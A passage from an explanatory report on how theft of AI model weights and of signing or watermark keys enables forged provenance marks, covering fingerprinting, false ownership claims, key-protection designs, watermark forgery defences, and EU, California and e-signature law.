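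The table compares what a thief can produce in each arrangement. For a mark trained into the weights, "key" means the secret the company uses to detect it, such as Stable Signature's reader or WoE's seed.

| How investigators recognise the content | Weights only | Key only | Weights and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server signs the finished output | The model's real output, unsigned | A valid signature on any file | The model's real output, signed |
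| A sampler favours certain words | The model's real text, unmarked | Marked text by any author | Marked text in the model's own style |
| Training has put a mark in the weights | Marked output | The mark on any picture, and probably on any text | Marked output, and an easier way to erase the mark |
| A separate network marks finished pictures | The model's real pictures, unmarked | The mark on any picture | The model's real pictures, marked |
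| Nobody adds a mark, and investigators test for the model | Output that passes, because the model made it | No key to steal | No key to steal |

### Does a mark in the weights help its owner?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compare three ways of protecting weights and favour a forensic watermark, a mark in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. They find that it needs few resources and is reasonably robust. It would help a company that suspects a rival service of running its model to prove it.

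The same kind of mark can hurt the company when the dispute is about content. Suppose a thief removes the filters from a stolen image model and produces pictures of a minister taking a bribe. If the weights contain Stable Signature, each picture carries the company's signature, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental match. The pictures might otherwise have been hard to trace to anyone. The company can say that a thief made them, but it might make the same claim if its own filters had failed.

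Giving every copy of the model its own signature reduces this problem. Fernandez and colleagues trained 1,000 decoders with different signatures and extrapolated to larger numbers. They estimated that the company could identify the right copy among 100,000 for 98% of unaltered pictures, and for 40% of pictures that someone had cropped, brightened and compressed. The test has to become stricter as the number of copies grows, as it does for a detector that tries many watermark keys. With 1,000 copies, a picture has to match 44 of the 48 bits instead of 41.

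Two people with different copies can defeat this simple test by averaging their models' weights. In Fernandez's experiments, the bits on which the two signatures agreed survived, and the rest came out at random. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits. Pictures from the averaged model would therefore match each signature on about 36 bits (those 24 plus, by chance, about half of the rest), well short of the 44 needed.

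PPMoE, a 2026 scheme by Liu and colleagues, gives each copy of a language model its own marks, which are harder to remove by averaging copies together. In its standard form, each customer gets a code with 16 positions and four possible values at each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The company trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each value at each position, and merges the 16 that spell a customer's code into that customer's copy, so it doesn't have to retrain the model for each customer. When the company puts a secret phrase into a question, the model's router selects a particular expert, and that choice reveals the value at one position of the code.

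The researchers traced every copy correctly in tests with up to 10,000 customers when they had access to the weights. In 234 of 240 attempts, they recovered the complete code from only the written answers to 128 questions. When customers averaged their copies, the standard code could identify every member of a group of up to five among 10,000 customers. A code with 12 positions and 16 possible values at each raised the limit to 20.

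The owner can read a copy's PPMoE code only by asking the secret questions or inspecting the weights. This lets the owner trace a leaked model once they have found it, but not trace a leaflet found online to the copy that wrote it. Stable Signature marks every picture a copy generates, so the owner can trace a picture directly to a copy.

Copy-specific marks have limits that better codes would not remove. If the thief takes the copy that runs the company's own service, his output carries the same mark as the service's. If he takes a customer's copy, the mark rules out the company's service as the source but points to the customer, who may also be a victim. If he takes the original, unmarked weights, he has no mark to remove. Both PPMoE and WoE depend on the company keeping those original weights secret.

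### False claims of ownership

A dishonest company can use an ownership test against a competitor that has stolen nothing. Many of these tests rely on fingerprints that an owner plants in its model, for example by training an image classifier to label certain abstract patterns as trucks. If a suspect's model makes the same mistakes, a judge concludes that the suspect copied the owner's model.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how an accuser can falsely claim that a competitor's model was stolen from his own. Slightly altered pictures that mislead one model often mislead others trained for the same task. The accuser collects such pictures, registers them as his model's secret test, and waits for a competitor to release a model that makes the same mistakes. In realistic settings, the researchers' false claims succeeded against all the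 image models they tried, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

Requiring the accuser to register his test with a trusted timestamp doesn't prevent this, because he can prepare the test before the competitor's model exists. The judge could demand more matching answers, but then a real thief could escape by altering his copy slightly. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes much the same attack and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist it.

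Timestamps help against people who fabricate evidence after obtaining the model. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes how someone can compute a counterfeit key that makes his own mark appear to be in another company's weights, without changing them. A thief can also add his mark on top of the owner's. If the owner registered the model and its mark before anyone else had access, the earlier date settles the dispute. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking which party can produce both the unmarked original and a version with only one mark. This test works as long as the thief didn't also take the original.

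Tests that compare the insides of two models can mislead as well. An experiment in *SELF* (2025) used specially chosen inputs to make a fingerprint called HuRef suggest that Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B came from Meta's Llama2-7B. The two models are unrelated, and the attacker changed neither. Thieves can also often avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that almost always defeat most existing fingerprints for language models.

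An honest owner may still struggle to prove a claim to an outsider. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such protections, explains that secrecy makes a mark harder to evade, but a neutral examiner needs evidence he can reproduce without learning keys or questions that somebody could reuse. To repeat a WoE test, for example, an examiner would need the seed and both versions of the company's weights, and any copies he kept could also be stolen.

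### How well do companies protect their weights?

The usual measure of security is a set of five levels that the American research institute RAND published in 2024. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, level 1 is likely to stop amateurs, and level 2 is likely to stop most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, and level 5 should stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

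The best-known leaks required far less capability than a level 5 attacker has. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but it appeared on BitTorrent within days, as Liu and colleagues recount in the PPMoE paper. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Its developer, the French company Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the leaked copy was watermarked, but not whether the watermark had identified the customer.

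LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had given copies to other people, so better security on the developers' servers would not have prevented the leaks. All three leaks became known because somebody published the weights, but a thief who wants to produce forgeries has good reason to keep his copy private.

Some AI companies have promised stronger protection. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said it would limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups, but it did not cover state-backed attackers who specifically targeted the company.

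The size of the weights gives them some protection even after a break-in. Rinberg and colleagues propose re-running a model's answers on separate machines to catch any in which an intruder has hidden pieces of the weights. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out one terabyte a day, they estimate that this check would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of ability. If that works equally well for large models, the theft would take about 13 days instead of 200.

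Slowing outgoing data does not protect a key, because keys are so small. Even at the rate behind the 200-day estimate, about 5 gigabytes a day, a typical 32-byte signing key would get out in a fraction of a second. A hardware security module can at least stop a signing key from leaving. Watermark keys, which every server running the model needs, are also small and usually aren't kept in such a module.

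## Which designs limit the damage of a theft?

A company can do little to slow the theft of a key, so some designs assume that a theft will happen and limit what the thief can do. These designs add expense, reduce speed or weaken privacy, and several stop outsiders from imitating a mark but don't stop someone who has the key.

### Keys that are hard to copy

An intruder can sign with a key kept in a hardware security module, as DigiNotar's did, but only while he has access to the module. Once the company shuts him out, he has no copy of the key to use elsewhere. The company has to buy the equipment and send every file's hash through it.

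Threshold signing removes the single place where the key exists. The company gives each of five machines a share of the key, and any three of them can sign together. Take again the small RSA signing key 7, whose public key is the pair 3 and 33:

1. The company picks a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 4x + x². The other two numbers, 4 and 1, are random.
2. It gives the five machines the curve's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 19, 28, 39 and 52. Then it deletes the curve and the key.
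3. Any three points determine a curve of this kind. For machines 1, 3 and 4, the rule for getting back to the key is 2 × 12 − 2 × 28 + 39 = 7.
4. The machines never do that sum, because whichever machine did it would then have the key. To sign a file with the hash 5, machine 1 raises 5 to the power 24, machine 3 to the power −56 and machine 4 to the power 39. (A negative power means division, which also works with remainders.) Multiplying the results adds the powers, which gives 5 to the seventh power. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 14, the same signature the whole key would have produced.

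Signing with shares of a key produces an ordinary signature, so checking tools need no changes. A thief with two shares can draw a curve through them from any possible key value, so he can't tell which key is the real one. Real schemes use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The company can also change the shares every night without changing the key, by adding the values of a new random curve that is zero at zero. A thief who copied two shares on Monday and a third on Tuesday then can't combine them to recover the key, but three shares from the same night still give him the whole key. One intruder may well break into five machines in an afternoon if they have the same software and the same administrator, so the shares need to be on machines that differ in both. In autumn 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still holding preview talks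 for its call for threshold schemes.

### Keys that work only for a while

A company can also limit the damage by replacing its keys often. Suppose a signing service gets a new key and certificate every day, and checking tools accept a signature only if it has a trusted timestamp from that day. A thief who steals the key on 10 June can then use it for forgeries only that day, even if nobody notices the theft. If the company does find out, it has to withdraw one day's signatures instead of several years' worth. Google takes this approach to its limit on the Pixel 10, which uses each key only once.

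Short key lifetimes don't help while the intruder still has access, because he can steal each new key as well. They also require frequent contact with a certificate authority and a timestamp authority, which a photographer in the field may not have.

Forward-secure signatures avoid the stream of certificates. The public key stays the same for years while the signing key changes every day, and each day's key cannot sign for earlier days. The cryptographer Ross Anderson suggested the idea in 1997, and Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a practical scheme in 1999.

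In their scheme, the signer squares its secret numbers at the end of each period, divides by a large fixed number, keeps the remainders as the new secrets and erases the old ones. Suppose the fixed number is 77 and Monday's secret is 10. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 for Tuesday's secret. Squaring 23 gives 529, which leaves 67 for Wednesday's. A thief who breaks in on Tuesday can calculate Wednesday's secret, but to sign for Monday he would have to find a number whose square leaves 23. That is easy with 77, but when the fixed number has 600 digits, nobody knows a practical way to do it without that number's prime factors, which the signer erased at the start.

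A forward-secure signature scheme can replace the camera's signing secret each day and delete the old one. Each signature includes its day, which the checker verifies. Monday's photographs therefore stay credible after a theft on Tuesday without any outside timestamp, which would suit a camera that spends weeks offline. The thief can still sign for Tuesday and every later day until an authority revokes the certificate, and somebody has to work out when the theft happened. A dishonest owner could also keep the old secrets and backdate pictures, which an independent timestamp would expose. C2PA's permitted algorithms do not include a forward-secure one, so cameras and checking tools would both have to change.

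### Public logs of signatures

Camera makers and AI companies could log their signatures the way certificate authorities log certificates. The signer would send a hash of each signature to a public log and attach the log's receipt to the file. Checking tools would reject files without a receipt, so a thief with the key would have to log any forgeries too.

A log exposes forgeries only if someone compares it with the signer's separate record of what it signed, because the thief's entries look exactly like the signer's. An AI service could make that comparison automatically every hour, but a photographer probably has no such record. An intruder who can edit the signer's record can also hide the forgeries, as the intruder at DigiNotar did. If nobody makes the comparison, the log may even do harm, because each forgery gets a genuine receipt.

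Storage for a public log is affordable. If the log recorded a 32-byte hash for each of half a billion items a day, the rate SynthID seems to have reached, it would grow by about 16 gigabytes a day. Privacy is a harder problem because the log shows how much each signer signs and when.

These designs do much less against misuse in place:

| Design | Does it stop misuse in place? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
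| Hardware module | No; the intruder can have it sign until the company shuts him out | Special equipment |
| Threshold signing, 3 of 5 | Only if at least three machines check each request for themselves | More machines, in separate hands |
| Short-lived certificates | No; he uses each new key in turn | Frequent contact with two authorities |
| Forward-secure signatures | No, though he cannot sign for earlier days | New signing and checking software |
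| Public log | No, though it can expose him if he cannot alter the records it is compared with | Signing activity becomes public |

None of them would have stopped Horshack's pug image, and a log would have shown an ordinary signature.

### Several watermark keys

Watermark keys need other defences because hardware modules don't suit them. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing one of several keys at random for each answer. The detector tries every key and accepts a text only if exactly one matches. An attacker who learns word preferences from thousands of answers unknowingly mixes preferences from different keys, so his forgeries tend to match two or more keys, which the detector treats as a sign of forgery.

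Suppose there are four keys and a forgery matches each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it matches exactly one is 4p(1 − p)³, which peaks at about 42% when p is one quarter. If a better imitation matches each key 80% of the time, the chance that it matches exactly one falls to 2.6%. Collecting more answers doesn't raise the 42% limit as long as the attacker can't sort them by key.

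In tests on four kinds of red-green watermark with a single key, 64–87% of attempts produced harmful text that passed the detector. With four keys, the rate fell to 15–26%. Against an attacker who trained their own model on the answers, four keys cut the rate from 74–82% to 1–6%. The detector missed 3% of genuine texts.

The defence weakens when the attacker can sort the answers by key. Attackers who didn't know which key had marked which answer grouped similar texts, which raised their success rate to as much as 62% for Unigram, the watermark with a fixed green list. For a watermark whose lists change with the context, the highest rate was 45%.

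A text that matches two keys may not be forged, since someone may have pasted two genuine answers together. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing such a text instead of automatically accusing someone of forgery.

The method works only if all four keys stay secret. A thief with any one of them can mark his own text with that key alone, and the detector will accept it. The method also doesn't catch someone who changes a few words in a genuine answer, because the edited text still matches a single key.

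### Watermarks tied to what an image shows

Extra keys don't help against the Bochum forgeries either, because the attacker copies the mark from one picture, and one picture has only one key. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tie the mark to the picture's meaning instead. Their system, Tripwire-WM, is for generators that turn a grid of random numbers into a picture. Some existing watermarks hide a secret pattern in which of these numbers are positive and which are negative, and leave their sizes random. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes as well:

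1. The generator makes a draft picture from the user's prompt.
2. A secret neural network summarises what the draft shows in 128 bits. Pictures made from the same prompt get similar summaries.
3. The software writes the summary into the sizes of the starting numbers and generates the final picture from them.
4. To check a picture, the detector works back to the starting numbers, reads the summary and compares it with a new summary of the picture it is checking.

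If someone transfers the mark from a picture of a harbour to a picture of a riot, the summaries don't match, so the detector rejects the riot picture and reports a forgery. The company can also use a serial number in the mark to identify which of its pictures the forger used.

When the forger had the company's own generator, the ordinary watermarks accepted 92% to 97% of new pictures made with a copied mark. Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% of these forgeries when the prompts were everyday captions, and 11% to 13% when they came from a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. It accepted none of the real photographs to which the forger had transferred a mark, and at least 99% of genuine marked pictures.

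Making a draft increases the time per picture from 3 seconds to 6. The summary is also coarse. It can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forger could probably replace one politician at a lectern with another.

The network that writes the summaries must also stay secret. In tests where the forger had that network but not the watermark key, the detector accepted up to 82.6% of forgeries. An added check, which slightly regenerates the picture and looks for a change in its summary, stopped every attack that Wang and colleagues tried, but they did not test forgers who adapt to it. Generating a picture requires both the network and the key, so a thief who breaks into the image servers would probably find both and could then give his own pictures matching watermarks.

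### Publishing half the key

Both of these defences assume that outsiders can't query the detector. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured the security risk of making a text detector public. Attackers could forge a red-green watermark in up to 79% of attempts if the detector gave a score for every word, but in only about 1% if it answered just yes or no.

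One design, by researchers mostly at Meta, splits the watermark between two keys. The software picks one of the keys at random for each word. The company that runs the model releases a detector with one key and keeps the other private. Genuine text scores about equally on both keys. A forger who works with the public detector raises the score on the public key but hardly changes the score on the private one, so the company can see the imbalance.

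Small imbalances also arise by chance, so the private detector takes the difference between the two scores at every word, randomly flips the signs of these differences 50,000 times, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the original. If that almost never happens, it reports tampering. The researchers set this test to wrongly flag about one genuine text in a thousand.

A careful forger pushes the public score only a little past the threshold, to keep the imbalance small. With word-by-word scores, his best attack passed both private tests 44.7% of the time. When he pushed the score higher, more of his forgeries were detected because of the imbalance, and the rate fell to 28.8%. A company that publishes only a yes-or-no answer would give him much less help. But the public detector uses only half of the evidence, so it needs longer texts than the private one to reach the same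 confidence.

The split limits what the company reveals by publishing one key, but not the damage if the other is stolen. A thief with both keys can mark text exactly as the company does, and the two scores will balance. Milis and colleagues did not test this case.

### Watermarks that contain a real signature

Hiding a digital signature in the text would let anyone check the watermark without being able to make it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes such a scheme, the first of its kind according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). The model writes a short passage, and the service signs a hash of it, then hides the signature in the words that follow, one bit at a time. To hide a 1, the service has the model retry the next few words until a public hash function turns them into a 1. A reader recovers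 the bits with the same function and checks the signature with the public key.

This takes a lot of text. If the software needs four tokens to hide each bit, a 512-bit signature takes 2,048 tokens, plus the passage it signs. A checker who has only an extract needs about twice as many, roughly 4,100 consecutive tokens or 3,000 words, to be sure that the extract contains one complete passage with its signature.

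The signed passage must also be unedited, because changing one word changes its hash and the signature fails. Fairoze and colleagues name the passage's length and the ease of removal as the main barriers to general use.

Later designs tolerate some editing. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) hides the signature in an error-correcting code, so the signature can survive changes to the words that carry it, but the signed passage itself must stay unchanged. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses a special signature that stays valid for texts close to the one signed. This brings back the problem that a small edit, such as deleting the word "not" from a leaflet, can reverse the meaning without invalidating the signature.

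For images, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proposes signing a numerical summary that barely changes when someone crops or compresses the picture. The scheme is secure only if nobody can make a different picture with a matching summary. Milis and colleagues interpret this work as showing that such a watermark is possible in principle but not achievable in practice until the summaries become more robust. They write that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

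A thief who stole the signing key could forge these watermarks too. But the key would be easier to guard than an ordinary watermark key. The detector would not contain it, and the service would use it once per passage instead of once per word, so a hardware module could hold it.

### Checking the company's own records

Gowal and colleagues suggest storing records of a service's output. A company could use these records to distinguish its service's output from that of a stolen copy of its model. This would work even if a thief had the signing key, the watermark key and the model weights, because his forgery would not be in the records. To get round this check, he would have to alter the records or get the service to produce the content for him.

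The company doesn't have to keep the files. Fernandez describes copy detection, which platforms use to recognise near-copies of known material. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Meta used it to find altered copies of false claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. For text, the company could store a hash of every run of ten words. A 200-word answer has 191 such runs. Quoting half of the answer would leave about 90 intact, but paraphrasing all of it would leave almost none.

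Hashes only partly protect users' privacy. They can't be turned back into text, but anyone with the record can hash a text they have or guess and look for a match. An employer who received an anonymous complaint could use the record to find out whether an AI service had written it, and for whom if the record includes account names. Intruders could do the same with a stolen copy, and courts could demand access. Deleting entries after a month would reduce this harm, but the company could then no longer recognise its older output.

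### When somebody breaks the algorithm

If someone found a fast way to compute private signing keys from public keys, it would be like stealing every key of that type at once, including those of certificate and timestamp authorities. Hardware modules and threshold signing would not help, because the forger would not need access to the machines that hold the keys. Revocation would not help either, because a new key of the same type would be just as weak, and the forger could use forged timestamps to backdate signatures.

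Genuine photographs could remain verifiable after a signature algorithm fails if someone prepared for it. A timestamp authority can stamp them again with a newer algorithm before the old one fails. Independent copies of a public log would also help, because the log links its entries with hash functions, which can stay secure when a signature algorithm fails. Red-green watermarks and SynthID-Text also rely on hash functions, so their keys would be unaffected.

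In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview broke a signature scheme called HAWK-256 in this way. It took two public keys and, within a few hours on one server, recovered keys that could sign in their owners' place. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard and that no deployed system was affected.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. NIST chose ML-DSA as one of the signature standards to replace RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the attack currently needs far more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier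 attacks, which were already infeasible, and also needs a large quantum computer. The group expects the attack to improve, but still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

Other findings remain secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. In its guidance, the agency does not say that anyone has broken these methods, and it leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

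A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the discovery as new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that the two companies also said their unpublished findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

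Content Credentials use RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Until someone names the affected algorithms, the public can't know whether the discovery would let anyone forge these signatures. If Whitehouse is right, any such forger would be a government.

Companies can prepare by making their algorithms easy to replace, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also urges organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. A cloud service can change its algorithm with a software update, but a camera can't if its signing chip supports only the old algorithm, and people may rely on its pictures for decades. A US executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2031 to move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms.

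CIRG also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A camera could sign each picture with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key, and a forger would have to break both if checking tools required two valid signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the extra size hardly matters for a photograph. It would rule out ML-DSA for a text watermark that contains its own signature, because at four tokens per bit, a checker would need an unedited extract of about 155,000 tokens, longer than most novels.

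## Who is held responsible when a mark may have been forged?

None of these designs rules out forgery, so an editor, a school or a court will sometimes face content that carries a valid mark even though somebody may have stolen the key. They might wrongly blame a company or a photographer for something a thief made, or wrongly believe a real author who uses the theft to disown his own work. The second error is a version of what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend, which is that guilty people can dismiss real evidence more easily once the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

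Whether people are more likely to blame a victim for a forgery or let someone disown a genuine item depends largely on whether the theft is public. While nobody knows of the theft, an innocent victim's denial sounds like any other excuse. Once it is announced, victims can cite it in their defence, but so can anyone who wants to disown something genuine. A dishonest signer can even publish his own key and then claim that a thief signed his old files. Trusted timestamps showing that the files were signed before he published the key weaken that claim, unless people believe him when he says the thief already had it.

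### What a valid mark is worth after a theft

Suppose a news agency signs every picture it distributes, and an editor receives two pictures with its valid signature. One shows a minister taking an envelope of cash, and the other shows an empty park bench. Going by the subject alone, she gives the minister's picture a one in five chance of being genuine (odds of 1 to 4), because plenty of people would like to fake it. She gives the bench picture odds of 99 to 1 of being genuine, because hardly anyone would bother to fake it.

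Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a genuine agency picture carries a valid signature than a fake does. Every genuine picture carries one. Suppose that, while the key is secret, one fake in 10,000 does too, perhaps because of a flaw like the one in Nikon's camera. The ratio is then 10,000, and the odds that the minister's picture is genuine rise to 2,500 to 1.

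Now the agency announces that somebody has stolen its key. If one in ten fakers has the key, the ratio drops to about 10 and the odds to 2.5 to 1. If every faker has it, the ratio is 1, and the mark doesn't change the editor's original odds.

| Who can sign with the key | Chance that the minister's picture is genuine | Chance that the bench picture is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agency | 99.96% | 99.9999% |
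| The agency and one faker in ten | 71% | 99.9% |
| The agency and every faker | 20% | 99% |

At worst, the theft lowers confidence in the bench picture by about one percentage point and in the minister's picture by about 80. The real difference is probably larger, because a thief is unlikely to use a stolen key to sign fake pictures of park benches. The share of fakes with valid signatures therefore rises most among damaging pictures.

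Other evidence can make up for much of the loss. Suppose a photographer with no connection to the agency also has a picture of the scene, and such a picture is 20 times more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. The odds rise from 2.5:1 to 50:1, a probability of about 98%. The minister's denial hardly changes the odds, because he would deny it either way.

### Reversal attacks

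Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Examples are a trivial AI edit to a real photograph and a generated image signed with a stolen certificate. They want checking tools to show a thumbnail of the original and outline the area that AI changed, so viewers can judge whether an edit matters and a trivial one doesn't discredit the whole photograph.

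Young and colleagues also listed 60 combinations of results that a tool could get from a file's signed record, its watermark and a stored fingerprint, assuming that a company had generated and signed the file in a secure cloud. Only 20 of the combinations justify high confidence. In these, either the file has a valid signed record that matches it, or its watermark leads to a matching record in the company's own store. They recommend that public tools consider showing only such results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators.

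That would protect some people from false blame, because a watermark alone would no longer be enough to publicly label a photograph as AI-made. It would do much less against a stolen signing key, because a forgery signed with that key has a valid record and so falls under the first situation. Young and colleagues also see people increasingly using AI-detection results to dismiss authentic content.

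### When two marks disagree

A file can carry both a signed record and a watermark, and the two can contradict each other. In March 2026, researchers made such files on purpose for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, hid a 256-bit watermark in each, and signed two versions of every image with the same key. In one version, the record listed an AI model as the image's creator. In the other, it listed an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the kind of source, an omission the C2PA specification allows.

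Both records were cryptographically valid. The researchers submitted an image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker, which showed the honest version as AI-generated and the misleading one as edited by a human, with no mention of AI. The checker's only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the certificate the researchers had made. A forger can produce the same contradiction without stealing a key, but a key stolen from a listed product would also avoid that warning.

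The researchers propose reading both marks and comparing them. Their detector recovered at least 97% of the watermark's bits from every unaltered marked image, compared with about 50% from unmarked images, the rate expected from guessing. When they compressed or cropped the images or simulated screenshots of them before signing, the detector still recovered 90% of the bits in the worst case, well above the 75% needed for detection. The combined check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. This result depended heavily on a robust watermark and controlled test conditions. The researchers did not test other watermarks or photographs from real cameras.

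Comparing the marks can reveal a contradiction but doesn't show which mark is false. The researchers call a file an "authenticated fake" if it has an AI watermark and a valid record that doesn't mention AI. A real photograph would get the same label if a forger used a stolen watermark key to mark it, then exported it from an ordinary editing app that signs its output. If a newspaper automatically rejected every such file, the forger could discredit any photograph this way. The photographer could respond with her signed original if she had kept it.

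### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output and make the marks detectable. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An EU amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the transition has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry.

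The Article requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't mention forgery or keys. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) interpret robustness as covering deliberate attacks as well as ordinary alterations. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

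Companies that sign the code must assess how well their marks resist copying and modification as well as removal, and whether their detectors identify a mark that somebody has changed "to misrepresent the origin of the content". But the code sets no minimum score, and each company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test.

Companies must also keep their private signing keys confidential, except where the setting makes that impossible, such as software running on a user's own computer. The code doesn't mention watermark keys by name, but it requires good security around a detector if uncontrolled access could endanger the marks, which covers part of the same risk.

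The code's rules for AI providers don't require a company to announce that a key has been stolen. The company has to correct substantiated shortcomings and cooperate when authorities ask, but it could replace the key without telling the public. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may help with cameras and apps. From 11 September 2026, it is due to require makers of connected products to report severe security incidents to the authorities within 24 hours and to inform affected users. The theft of a camera maker's signing keys would probably count as a severe incident. But most people who see a forged photograph don't own the camera, so they might never hear about the theft.

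Two other EU policies could make it harder to respond when a watermark key is stolen or exposed. Under the code, a company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises content marked earlier. A company that stops accepting a leaked key in order to block forgeries may break this rule. The Commission also wants detection that ideally runs on people's own devices. With most of today's watermarks, that would mean giving everyone the secret needed to forge them.

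Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to mark content concerns how it was made, not who made it, and a mark should not influence a decision on whether the content is illegal. The code encourages companies to include their name in the signed record but doesn't require it. A company that gets its marks from a supplier remains responsible for showing that they comply. If Google's watermark turned out to be easy to forge, Google's partners would therefore have to answer to the authorities for their own use of it.

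The code's most useful provision for people who dispute a mark may be that anyone who runs a check can download a signed result that includes a hash of the content and the time. An accused photographer could use this to prove what the detector reported about her picture on a given day. For text, however, Bontcheva and colleagues let companies restrict detectors to verified experts, a category that includes schools but not their students.

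### What California requires

An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the start of California's 2024 AI Transparency Act to 2 August 2026. The Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio, but not text. Each file must contain a hidden disclosure that gives, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free detection tool.

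The Act requires the disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. It doesn't require the disclosure to be difficult to forge, or require companies to protect their keys or announce a theft. The amendment added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Platforms, for example, must not knowingly strip provenance data. The new duties also focus on keeping marks in place.

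The gap matters more in California than in Europe because a Californian mark has to name a company, so a forged one falsely identifies that company as the source. The mark's unique identifier could help the company defend itself if it kept a list of the identifiers it had issued, but a thief could copy a real identifier from a genuine image. To expose the copy, the company would need a record of which image each identifier belonged to.

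### How electronic-signature law divides the loss

The EU's regulation on electronic signatures (eIDAS) deals with compromised keys much more fully. It creates a class of audited certificate authorities called qualified trust service providers. If one of them has a security breach with a significant impact, it must notify its supervisor and the people affected within 24 hours. When a customer asks it to revoke a certificate, it must publish the revocation within 24 hours, and the certificate becomes invalid on publication. If someone suffers a loss because the authority broke its obligations, the law presumes the authority was at fault unless it proves otherwise. With a non-qualified authority, the claimant has to prove fault.

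Suppose a thief copies a company's signing key in June. The company finds out and requests revocation on 1 September, but the authority doesn't publish it until 10 September. A customer who relied on a forged contract on 5 September can claim against the authority, but one who relied on a forged contract in July can't, because the authority had done nothing wrong by then. The July customer has to pursue the thief, or the company for guarding its key badly, and eIDAS leaves the claim against the company to national law.

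Under a model law that UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 2001, signers must take reasonable care of their keys. Once they know a key has been compromised, they must also warn people likely to rely on their signatures without undue delay. Signers who fail to do this bear the legal consequences. People who rely on a signature bear the consequences if they don't take reasonable steps to check whether its certificate has been revoked.

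| | AI Act with its code | California's Act | eIDAS, for qualified certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
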